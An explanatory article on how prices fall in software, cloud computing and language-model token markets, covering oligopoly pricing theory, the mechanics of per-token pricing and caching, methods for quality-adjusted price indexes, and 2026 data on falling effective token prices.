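# Price erosion in software, cloud computing and AI models

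## How prices are set when few firms compete

Price erosion is a lasting fall in the price of a product of given quality. The markets for office software, server software and rented computing power each began with a few firms charging high prices for products that differed from one another. Prices fell as rivals caught up, free versions appeared and production became cheaper. Firms that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are now cutting their prices too. Whether they are doing so for the same reasons, and whether their prices will settle as they did in the earlier markets, depends on how firms set prices when only a few compete.

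An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, each large enough to influence the price. A commodity is a product that buyers treat as interchangeable between sellers, so they choose by price. Standard-grade wheat is a commodity, and a word processor that can open files from competing programs may become one.

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Fixed cost, such as the cost of writing a program or training a language model, does not depend on how much a firm sells. In technology markets, fixed cost is usually much larger than marginal cost. *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (Varian, 2001) gives the example of a chip plant, which can cost several billion dollars to build and equip, while one more chip costs a few dollars. The paper treats a large fixed cost and zero marginal cost as the normal case for information goods such as software. Language models are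 closer to the chip plant, because every answer uses computing, which costs money.

The markup is the amount by which price exceeds marginal cost. To compare markups across products, economists divide by the price, which gives the Lerner index, named after Abba Lerner, who published it in 1934 while still a graduate student:

L = (P − c) / P

Here P is the price and c is the marginal cost. A firm that sells at marginal cost has an index of 0, and the index approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes a negligible share of the price.

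### When the products are identical

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described what happens when two firms sell the same thing and compete on price. Suppose it costs each firm $1 to supply a million tokens (the small pieces of text used to measure language-model use), and both charge $5. One firm cuts its price to $4.99 to take every customer, and the other responds with $4.98. Each firm gains by undercutting the other at any price above $1. At $1, a further cut would mean a loss on each sale, and an increase would send every buyer to the rival. The only stable outcome is therefore for both to charge $1 and earn no markup.

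In Bertrand's model, two sellers are enough to push price down to cost, and adding more changes nothing. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because many markets with two or three sellers don't behave this way. The result requires buyers who see no difference between the products, compare prices easily and can switch freely. The sellers must have equal costs, and each must be able to serve the whole market. They must also act as if they compete only once, since firms that face each other year after year can learn not to undercut a high price. If any of these conditions fails, price can stay above cost.

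### When one product is better

Sellers A and B still have a marginal cost of $1 per million tokens, but their products now differ, and buyers value A's at $10 and B's at $7. Buyers choose the product with the larger gap between value and price. B can't charge less than $1 without losing money, and at $1 its gap is $6. A has to match that gap, so it can charge up to $4. At exactly $4 buyers are indifferent, but at $3.99 they choose A. At a price of $4, A's Lerner index is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75.

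The highest price A can charge equals B's marginal cost plus A's quality lead, meaning how much more buyers would pay for A's product than for the next best one. If B improves its product, A's lead shrinks and its highest price falls.

| Value of B's product | A's quality lead | A's highest price | A's Lerner index | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | 0.75 | $6.00 |
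| $9.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.33 | $8.50 |
| $10.00 | $0 | $1.00 | 0 | $9.00 |

The price falls by three quarters between the first row and the last, even though A's product and every firm's costs stay the same.

One feature of this example is unrealistic. All buyers are alike, so A takes the whole market and B sells nothing. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, gave buyers different incomes, so that richer ones pay more for quality and the weaker product finds customers among the rest. Firms in their model first decide whether to enter, then choose a quality, then set a price, and production costs nothing. If two firms pick the same quality, they are back with Bertrand and both earn zero. If the qualities differ but are close, revenues are

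- weaker firm: ((b − 2a)/3)² × (u₂ − u₁)/u₁
- better firm: ((2b − a)/3)² × (u₂ − u₁)/u₂

where a and b are the lowest and highest incomes, and u₁ and u₂ the lower and higher quality. Both expressions grow with the gap u₂ − u₁. Take incomes from 1 to 3 and qualities of 9 and 10. The better firm earns 0.28 in the model's units and the weaker one 0.012. Raise the top quality from 10 to 11, and the better firm's revenue climbs to 0.51. The weaker firm's revenue doubles to 0.025, although its own product is the same as before. A rival that pulls ahead has stopped fighting for the same customers.

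Adding a third firm eliminates all the firms' profits, because at least two of the three end up at the highest possible quality and the price there drops to cost. If entry costs even a little, only two firms enter. Shaked and Sutton proved this for a market in which the highest income is between two and four times the lowest. A wider spread can leave room for more products, so the limit is not always two. The useful part of the result is that firms compete away their markups when they sell the same quality, but not necessarily when their qualities differ.

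The leading firm may do even better when it sells information goods. Jones and Mendelson (*Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods*, 2011) found that when information goods differ in quality, the leading firm behaves almost like a monopoly, even if any firm can enter the market. They attributed the difference from industrial goods to the structure of costs.

### Why a price of $1 leaves the training bill unpaid

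In the last row of the table, both sellers charge $1 per million tokens and spend $1 to supply them, so neither can recover the cost of creating its product, however much it sells. Suppose A spent $300 million training its model. At a price of $4, it earns $3 on each million tokens and needs to sell 100 trillion tokens to recover that. At $1.50, it needs to sell 600 trillion.

Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for language models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A seller with all of that March traffic would recover $300 million in under four weeks at $4 and in about 22 weeks at $1.50.

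The same difficulty arises for anything that is expensive to create and cheap to copy. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) notes that a price near zero would let everyone who values the good have it but would not bring in the revenue to pay for development.

This is also why a high Lerner index does not prove that a firm earns monopoly profits. Elzinga and Mills (2011), in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, describe an antitrust case in which the US Department of Justice relied on an estimate that demand for Kodak's film had a price elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1% price rise would cut the quantity sold by 2%. A profit-maximising firm's Lerner index is one divided by that elasticity, so Kodak's was 0.5 and its price was twice its marginal cost. The Department said Kodak was earning monopoly profits. The court disagreed in 1995, because the film business had enormous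 expenses that short-run marginal cost leaves out. Elzinga and Mills also argue that marginal-cost pricing is "neither feasible nor desirable" for industries such as software. An index of 0.75 means that A has room to set its price, but whether it makes a profit depends on volume and on the training bill.

### How the price falls, and what can hold it up

The two-seller example shows the main ways a price can fall, and the simplest is cheaper production. If new hardware halves both sellers' marginal cost to $0.50, B can cut its price to $0.50, and A has to cut its price to $3.50. Buyers receive the whole saving because both sellers' costs fell. A's markup is still $3 and its Lerner index has risen to 0.86, so a falling price doesn't show that a leader is losing its power to set prices. If only A's cost had fallen, its price would have stayed at $4 and A would have kept the extra $0.50.

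The second route, shown in the table, is for B to close A's quality lead, which requires B to improve more than A does. If both products become worth $5 more to buyers, the lead is still $3 and the price is still $4. The quality-adjusted price, which accounts for improvements in the product, has then fallen even though the list price is the same.

A free substitute can push the price lower than either. If volunteers give away a program that is worth $7 to buyers and runs on their own machines at no charge, B cannot sell and A can charge at most $3. If the free program is worth $9, A can charge no more than its own cost of $1. With language models, someone still has to pay for the computing, so the price floor stays near $1. A firm that runs a model it did not have to train can stay in business indefinitely at a price just above $1, but B cannot, because it has its own training costs to cover.

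Other forces push prices up. A customer who would lose $2 per million tokens by moving to B (a switching cost) will pay A up to $6. If B lacks the capacity to serve everyone, the buyers it turns away can buy only from A. If B stops competing, A can charge the full $10.

### How language models are sold

The sellers in the example charge one price per million tokens, but real sellers charge several. A token is a short run of text, which OpenAI estimates at roughly four characters or three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are the text a customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model generates. For models that reason before answering, output tokens include reasoning that the customer may never see.

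Output costs more than input because the model produces output one token at a time but can read a prompt in a single pass (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Cached input, which is text the model has already processed and does not have to process again, is the cheapest category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8, $0.20 and $40 for the same categories. The bill is the sum of each category's tokens times its rate.

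Caching matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and resends the whole history at each one. For example, a step might have 100,000 tokens of cached history, 5,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 tokens of output. This example leaves out the small charge for storing the new text.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Bill for the step | Average per million tokens |
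|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.25 | $2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0.14 | $1.31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.001 | $0.0005 | $0.001 | $0.0025 | $0.02 |

GPT-6 Astra's published input and output rates are 25% higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, but this step costs 79% more on GPT-6 Astra. Of the $0.11 difference, $0.08 comes from the cached rate. The published rate is the list price. The effective price is the average customers pay per million tokens after caching, discounts and choice of model, and it can move quite differently from the list price.

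Discounts and surcharges widen the gap. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the price list in force from 31 August 2026, halves the input and output rates for batch jobs, where the customer can wait for the answer. OpenAI doubles its input rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

GPT-6 Luna, the small model in the last row, costs a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra in every category. Varian uses the term "versioning" for this strategy, in which one seller offers several qualities at several prices so that customers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. But the seller then competes with itself, because a customer who would have paid for the best version may buy the cheap one instead.

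Demirer and colleagues divide the firms in this market by what they do. Creators, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models. Inference providers run trained models on their own or rented computers and sell the answers. They include the big cloud companies and specialists such as Together AI and Cerebras. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through a single connection and charge a fee, which at OpenRouter is 5.5% on purchases of credit. During 2025 the number of creators on OpenRouter grew from 43 to 85 and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90.

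Most of that growth came from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only from its creator and the partners its creator chooses, so there is little price competition over the same model. Anthropic's August price list shows Claude Opus 5 at $5 for input and $25 for output on its own service, with the same standard rates on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An open-weight model may have more than twenty providers, all selling output from the same model. Their products are about as close to Bertrand's identical products as this market gets, although providers still differ in speed and reliability.

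Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but open-weight models handled less than 30% of tokens. Many buyers evidently see a quality advantage in closed models that the benchmarks don't measure. The two-seller example depends on what buyers would pay, which benchmark scores indicate only roughly.

Businesses get metered access of this kind through an API (a connection that lets one program call another), but AI companies also sell subscriptions. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.2 by the token and includes it in several paid plans. Subscribers pay a flat fee and nothing extra per token until their allowance runs out, and OpenAI caps that allowance over five hours and over a week. A subscriber who uses little of the allowance may pay far more per token than the list price, while a heavy user may pay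 far less. Metered pricing is becoming more common for large companies. OpenAI has replaced per-message rates with per-token rates on eligible ChatGPT Enterprise contracts.

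## How a price fall is measured when the product keeps improving

The models on sale in December 2026 do far more than those of 2024, so comparing their prices per million tokens is a poor way to measure price erosion. Economists have to estimate a quality-adjusted price, which no seller publishes, and different methods can give opposite answers about whether it rose or fell. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) applied three methods to the models sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. One gave a fall of 71% a year and another a fall of 17%. The third gave a fall of 14% or a rise of about 11%, depending on whether models were weighted by usage.

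### One market, several answers

Suppose buyers use 100 million tokens of model A in year 1, at $10 per million. In year 2, A's list price is still $10, but nobody buys it. Model C matches A's quality and costs $1 per million tokens. Model B is better than both and costs $10. Buyers use 90 million tokens of B and 10 million of C.

The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, which is the effective price over the whole market. Buyers spend $1,000 in year 1 and $910 in year 2, so the average falls 9%, from $10 to $9.10. This treats a token of B as the same thing as a token of A, so it leaves out the improvement that most of the market got at the old price. The average can even rise while the price of a given quality falls. If B cost $12, the average would rise to $10.90, although anyone content with A's quality could now have it for $1.

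A matched-model index avoids comparing unlike products by tracking each product's own price. It averages the price changes of products on sale in both periods and links these averages from one period to the next. Here only A is on sale in both years 1 and 2, at $10 each time, so the index shows no change. B and C enter in year 3, when their prices are compared with their own year 2 prices, so the index never counts the drop from A's $10 to C's $1. The method captures price falls when sellers cut the prices of existing products, but misses them when sellers leave those prices alone and launch something better.

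A third approach is to pick a level of performance and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The cheapest model that performs at least as well as A was originally A itself, at $10, and is now C, at $1, a fall of 90%.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | $10 | $10 | 0% |
| Average price paid | $10 | $9.10 | −9% |
| Price of A's level of performance | $10 | $1 | −90% |

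All three figures are correct. A buyer who needed nothing better than A saves 90%, but only a tenth of the tokens went to the model that offers the saving.

### Putting a price on quality

The hedonic method uses every model on sale and estimates how much of each price is payment for quality. It fits an equation to all the prices at once:

ln P = α + ΣβX + δD

P is the price of one product at one date, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each X is a characteristic that buyers pay for, such as a benchmark score or the memory of a rented computer. Its β is the estimated effect of one more unit on the log price. D is 0 for prices from the first period and 1 for prices from the second, and α is a constant. δ is the gap in log price between two products with the same characteristics, one sold in each period, so the percentage change in price is e^δ − 1.

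In the three-model example, let X be 0 for A and C and 1 for B. The four listings are A in year 1 and A, B and C in year 2. B is the only model of its quality, so β adjusts to fit its price exactly and δ depends only on A and C. The average of their log prices in year 2 is the log of $3.16, compared with the log of $10 in year 1. That makes δ −1.15, and since e^−1.15 is 0.32, the estimated price has fallen 68%. This calculation counts A's year 2 price even though nobody pays it. Weighting each listing by tokens sold removes that price, so C's is the only year 2 price that affects δ, which becomes −2.30, a fall of 90%.

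*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) uses the posted prices of Amazon's rented computers, along with their processor power, memory, disk space, operating system and region. In early 2014 Amazon replaced most of its range with much better machines at roughly the old prices. The regression for that quarter gave a δ of −0.329, and e^−0.329 is 0.72, so the quality-adjusted price had fallen 28%. A chart of the posted prices shows no such drop. Byrne and colleagues had no sales figures, so they counted every listing equally, as in the 68% calculation.

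They also made two refinements that are now common. They ran a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring quarters and linked the results, which lets β change, since buyers may value a gigabyte of memory less in 2016 than in 2009. They also applied a small correction based on the estimated variance of δ, because errors in δ do not cancel out once δ is used as an exponent.

When there is only one characteristic, simple arithmetic connects δ to the prices on display:

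δ = change in average log price − β × change in average quality

A hedonic index adjusts prices for quality, so it can fall even when no seller has cut a price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separates the effects of list prices and model quality in an index of AI prices. It finds that the average list price rose slightly, so the entire fall in the index came from better models.

Measuring quality is therefore critical, and it is much harder for a language model than for a server. A server's memory can be counted in gigabytes, but a model's capability has to be inferred from tests. Zhu estimated it from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, then checked whether any of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models from different years. Six did, which could happen if test questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the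 ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but in one version of the index it cut the annual price fall from 59% to 32%. The regression uses the size of the quality differences between models, which can change even when the ranking hardly does. In the version that Zhu had specified in advance, the effect on the price fall was smaller and could have been due to chance.

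Hedonic regressions often omit other qualities that buyers pay for, such as reliability. If newer models are more reliable at the same benchmark score, the index understates the fall in price. The regressions also usually use list prices, so the index doesn't capture discounts.

### A fixed standard and a finished task

Finding the cheapest model above a bar needs no regression, but someone has to choose the bar. In the example, a bar at B's level can't be used to measure a price change from year 1, because no model reached it that year. Zhu tried two bars on the same data, set at the median and at the top quarter of models on sale in January 2025. The lowest price above the bar fell 37% a year using the median and 57% a year using the top quarter. The measure also depends on a single listing at each date. If the cheapest model is slow, or does well on the benchmark but badly at real work,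 few buyers will benefit from its price.

All four measures so far price tokens, and a customer wants a piece of work done. The cost of a completed task is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The cost of a completed task can rise or fall while the price per token stays the same. Suppose model A and its successor, model B, are both priced at $10 per million tokens. A uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so an attempt costs $0.20 and a completed task costs $0.40 on average. B succeeds nine times in ten. If B uses 27,000 tokens per attempt, a completed task costs $0.30, or 25% less than with A. If B's reasoning is longer and it uses 54,000 tokens per attempt, a completed task costs $0.60, or 50% more than with A.

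The quality-adjusted cost of a task comes closest to what a business cares about, but it is the hardest measure to build. It requires the number of tokens each model used at each date, and it leaves out the value of tasks that no earlier model could complete. Zhu had token counts only for July and August 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month, so about two thirds of the observations relied on a count taken later. The three resulting series differed on whether the cost had risen or fallen, and none was precise enough to settle the question.

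### Microsoft's prices, 1993 to 2001

Software raised the same difficulties long before language models did. *Price Indexes for Microsoft's Personal Computer Software Products* (Abel, Berndt and White, 2003) builds matched-model indexes from Microsoft's internal sales database, covering July 1993 to June 2001. Microsoft originally sponsored the research while it was facing antitrust allegations, and evidence of falling prices was useful to it. The paper describes the opinions as the authors' own.

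The database helped Abel and colleagues avoid a problem with earlier studies, which had mostly used shop and mail-order prices. By 2001, most of Microsoft's application sales were volume licences to organisations, and most copies of Windows reached buyers through computer makers. Abel and colleagues treated two sales as the same product only if they had the same sales channel, licence type, buyer status (academic or not) and version.

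| Product | Price change, 1993–2001 |
|---|---|
| Excel, sold alone | −9% |
| Excel, including copies inside Office | −49% |
| Word, sold alone | −50% |
| Word, including copies inside Office and Works | −59% |
| Office | −32% |
| Desktop operating systems | −3% |
| All these products | −29% |

The two Excel figures differ so much because customers stopped buying Excel by itself. Copies sold alone made up about 35% of Excel licences in 1993 and less than 1% in 2001, and nearly all the rest came inside Office, the bundle that also included Word. In a hypothetical example from Abel and colleagues, Word and Excel cost $100 each and Office costs $150, so a customer who wanted both and switches to Office pays 25% less, though no price has changed. An index of stand-alone Excel omits that saving. To include it, Abel and colleagues used Microsoft's internal split of Office revenue between the programs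 and averaged the result with stand-alone sales.

Whether that saving counts as a price cut depends on whether Excel in a bundle and Excel in its own box are the same product. Abel and colleagues' price index for Word fell 10.64% a year when they combined stand-alone and bundled copies, and 8.38% when they kept the two separate. In a separate check, they treated all versions of a program as one product, and their index for all products fell 2.16% a year instead of 4.26%, or about 16% over eight years instead of 29%.

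The 9% figure for stand-alone Excel is even less reliable. A matched-model index needs weights, usually the quantities sold in either the earlier or the later period. From 1993 to 2001, the stand-alone Excel index rose 50% when weighted by the earlier year's sales and fell 45% when weighted by the later year's. The published figure is the geometric mean of the two and uses only about nine matched products a year.

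None of these indexes allows for improvements between versions. Word 6 counted as a different product from Word 5, so better features did not affect the index unless Microsoft also changed the price of a version already on sale. Abel and colleagues therefore think the true falls were larger. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP figures, had reached a similar view of software in general. It compared a matched-model index with a hedonic one for 1985 to 1993 and found that the hedonic index fell 6.3 percentage points a year faster. From 2000, the Bureau took half that gap, 3.15 points a year, off the official software price index. This adjustment was a compromise, but it was still large compared with the 4.26% annual fall that Abel and colleagues measured.

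### Official statistics on cloud prices

That official software index came from a different agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also tracks what businesses pay for rented computing. By default the bureau uses matched models, comparing the price of the same product from one period to the next. When a provider replaced one service with another, the bureau's practice as of 2023 was to assume that the price had changed by the average for similar products over the same period. If those prices had not changed, the replacement counted as no price change, however much faster the new machine was. Amazon's 2014 overhaul would therefore have little effect on an index built this way.

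The Bureau of Labor Statistics does use hedonic regressions for microprocessors. Its equation has the same form as the one above, with a dummy for the later period and a correction for converting logs back into prices. Two of its economists tried the same approach on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, using prices from 2017 to 2019. Processor speed was hard to compare because Amazon published its own rating of computing power at the time, but its two rivals had no equivalent, so the economists also tried the chips' technical specifications. The two measures gave similar results for Amazon. The economists found price changes there only in quarters when services entered or left the range, because the prices of continuing services never changed.

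The economists presented this as something the Bureau of Labor Statistics might adopt, and the agency's *PPI Research* page lists it with its experimental work. The published series that includes cloud computing, in the agency's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, rose 23% from December 2000 to April 2026, from 100 to 122.7. Byrne and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that Amazon's quality-adjusted computing prices fell about 7% a year from 2009 to 2016. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the official series also covers payroll processing and other outsourced data work, but a reader who took it as the price of cloud computing would conclude that the price had not fallen.

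## How far AI token prices have fallen

How far token prices have fallen depends on the measure. By the end of 2025, the price of matching the best model of 2023 had fallen to about a thousandth of its level two years earlier. The average price businesses pay per million tokens roughly halved during 2026. The list price of the best models has stayed about the same since late 2023.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

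*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave an early estimate that prices were falling tenfold a year. It tracked the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 the only such model was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score at $0.06 per million. For a score of at least 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

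Appenzeller searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so he may have missed cheaper ones and understated the fall in prices. He may also have overstated it if MMLU's questions had leaked into training data. His estimate stops in November 2024.

Demirer and colleagues extended the measurement to December 2025. They grouped models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks, and tracked the lowest input price in each group. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or 97% a year. The price of matching o1, OpenAI's late-2024 reasoning model, fell at least as fast.

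Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task used as the standard. The 900-fold rate could only be sustained briefly, because it would reduce a $60 price to less than a hundredth of a cent in two years.

Prices fell much more slowly at Zhu's two bars, by 37% and 57% a year. Part of the gap probably comes from where each series starts. GPT-4 had few rivals in 2023, so the price of its performance had a long way to fall once others caught up. Half the models on sale in January 2025 met Zhu's median bar, and the cheapest of them already had a low price.

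The thousandfold figure also refers to the price per input token, so the cost of an answer has fallen by less when the cheaper model generates more output.

### What businesses pay on average

Cheap models lower the average price only if buyers choose them, and in 2025 buyers on OpenRouter mostly moved to better models instead. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price, weighted by tokens sold, stayed close to $1 per million input tokens all year and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same months, the Intelligence Index score of the model behind the median token rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.44. OpenRouter did not report cached tokens, so if caching grew during the year, the true average price fell even though this series did not.

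Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates the average price its American customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens after caching and discounts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41% in 2026, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gives prices of $0.48 for OpenAI, down 38% since 1 August, and $0.90 for Anthropic, down 22%. Anthropic's customers had paid nearly double OpenAI's price all year. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking.

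Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, put Ramp's index in late October 48% below its late-February peak of $1.22, or at about $0.63. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, then reported a further 21% fall over the month to 11 November. Combining the two readings gives a price of roughly $0.50.

Ramp has published other averages that do not match this index. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reported that businesses paid an average of $10 per million tokens in early 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025. A separate Ramp table gives an average of $0.72 for April 2026, far below the index's peak only weeks earlier. The table is still useful for comparing models. Businesses paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, whose list rates were $5 for input and $30 for output, and $0.07 for the small GPT-5-nano. The GPT-5.5 average could be so far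 below the input rate only if most of the tokens were cached.

The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* from Silicon Data, which sells price data on computing, covers a wider market. It is a daily average price across frontier and open-weight providers. The index began in December 2025 and had nearly doubled by May, according to 财联社's *token支出指数较5月份高点大幅下跌近20%* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. It peaked at $2.07 and fell to $0.97 on 31 August, a figure reported in 金融界's *Token支出指数创下历史新低 自峰值已腰斩* (2026). It must then have recovered a little, because Phillips describes it dropping below $1 again in October. By early November it was $0.89, according to 中财网's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026).

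Two narrower series also show falling prices. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reproduces an October chart from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes customers' requests to many models. In the chart, the cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许) reports that the data firm Ornn's index of what Anthropic's customers pay fell from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October. The article's summary says the halving took six months, so the speed of the fall is uncertain.

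| Series | High point in 2026 | Later reading | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22, late February | about $0.63, late October | 48% |
| Silicon Data: all providers | $2.07, late May | $0.89, early November | 57% |
| Vercel: its gateway | April level | 43.3% of April, October | 57% |
| Ornn: Anthropic only | over $1.70, mid-September | $0.83, October | over 50% |

All four declines are measured from a high point or from the spring, which makes them look larger. If Silicon Data's index nearly doubled on its way to $2.07, it began at a little over $1, so the November reading was perhaps a fifth below the starting level. The price levels also differ between sources. Ramp's figure for Anthropic's customers was $0.90 in early September, about half of Ornn's figure a week or so later. The direction and rough size of the 2026 fall are well supported, but none of these dollar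 figures can be treated as the price of a token.

The average price of a token can fall because prices drop, customers move to cheaper models or caching increases. Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of moving to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to frontier models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's Sol) fell from 53% in August to 45% in early September. Kharazian found that frontier models accounted for 67.7% of spending in September as a whole. If 45% of tokens accounted for that share of spending, frontier tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. At that ratio, moving from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by only about 7%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's effective prices fell several times as much over the same weeks, so most of the decline came from lower prices, more caching or shifts between models within the frontier or non-frontier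 group.

Caching probably matters a good deal. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that long sessions with agents lower the average because so much of their input is cached.

### The list price of the best model

The table lists the input prices of some leading models at launch. The prices come from Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), *Prices Tumble*, Woolf and Willison (2026), whose blog tracks model prices.

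| Launch | Model | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | $15 |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | $10 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

Nearly all of the fall came before the end of 2023. Since then the price of a new flagship has moved between $8 and $15, and output has become more expensive. Output cost $30 per million tokens with GPT-4 Turbo and costs $40 with the two newest models. A customer who sends three times as much text as the model writes would have paid an average of $15 per million tokens in November 2023 and would pay $16 now, for a far more capable model. Appenzeller noticed the pattern in 2024, when o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

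Sellers of closed models rarely changed their prices. In Demirer and colleagues' data, weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions usually launched at the old version's price, as when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The flagship price has fallen 20% since June 2026, as part of a wider round of cuts. Google, however, was due to end an introductory offer in December and double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon from $2 for input and $10 for output to $4 and $20.

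The most expensive model isn't always the best. Willison reported that in October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $4 for input, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and cost $10. The top-scoring model on that index thus cost less than half of what GPT-4 Turbo had cost. The flat line in the table shows what sellers charge for their largest models, and buyers may find equal or better performance in the next tier down.

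Du's paper shows the same contrast statistically, with prices falling fast for cheap models and hardly at all for flagships. Du collected 62 launch prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted them into three tiers by input price and fitted a steady rate of decline to each. R² is the share of the variation in price that the fitted curve explains.

| Tier | Input price | Time for price to halve | Fall per year | R² |
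|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.19 |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.31 |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.03 |

These curves fit badly. They do not account for about 70% of the variation even in the middle tier, or for almost any of it in the flagship tier. The sorting is a bigger problem because Du defines the tiers by price. A flagship model that drops from $6 to $4 leaves its tier, so the drop does not appear in that tier's trend.

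Du also breaks the rule in the example of the middle tier's decline, which runs from GPT-4 at $30 through GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and GPT-4o at $5 to GPT-4.1 at $2. The first two prices belong in the flagship tier. The fitted curve for the middle tier starts at $60.73, twelve times the tier's ceiling. Counting the early GPT-4 models as flagships would have given the flagship tier a much clearer decline and the middle tier a weaker one.

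Du attributes persistently high flagship prices to a premium for reasoning models, which cost an average of 31.5 times as much as other models. The ratios for the four quarters were 83.3, 18.8, 0.51 and 23.4, so the average doesn't represent any of them well. The headline figure of a 600-fold fall in under six years compares GPT-3, the most expensive product of 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that, at $0.10, was one of the cheapest of 2025.

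The big American developers' lowest prices have recently been as flat as their highest, though the models have improved. In November 2026 the cheapest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost $0.10 for input, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Some other models cost less.

### How much a cached token changes the price

The published input and output rates miss a large part of the 2026 fall. Claude Opus 5 launched in July at $5 per million input tokens, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input. Its successor, Opus 5.5, charges $4, $20 and $0.20. For an agent that reads 95% of its tokens from the cache, with 4% new input and 1% output, the cost of a million tokens is

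- Opus 5: 0.95 × $0.50 + 0.04 × $5 + 0.01 × $25 = $0.925
- Opus 5.5: 0.95 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $4 + 0.01 × $20 = $0.55

The bill falls 41%, about twice the 20% cut in the prices of new input and output. The lower cached rate accounts for $0.285 of the $0.375 saved. With less caching, the saving shrinks towards 20%. It is 27% when 80% of tokens are cached, 15% are new input and 5% are output.

On the 95% mix, a million tokens cost $1.85 with Claude Fable 5 in June, when cached input was $1, and $0.91 with Fable 5.2 in November. The effective price of Anthropic's flagship halved in five months, while its input and output rates fell by a fifth. Fable 5.2 now costs a user with this mix slightly less per token than Opus 5 did in July.

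Woolf goes further and puts cached reads at 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend, so he treats a 75% cut in the cached rate as a 70% to 75% cut in the cost of using the model. His range is plausible as a share of tokens but not of spending. Output on Fable 5 cost 50 times as much per token as cached input, so cached reads would make up 96% of the bill only if the model wrote fewer than one token in every thousand. In the example above, cached reads are 95% of Opus 5's tokens but 51% of its cost.

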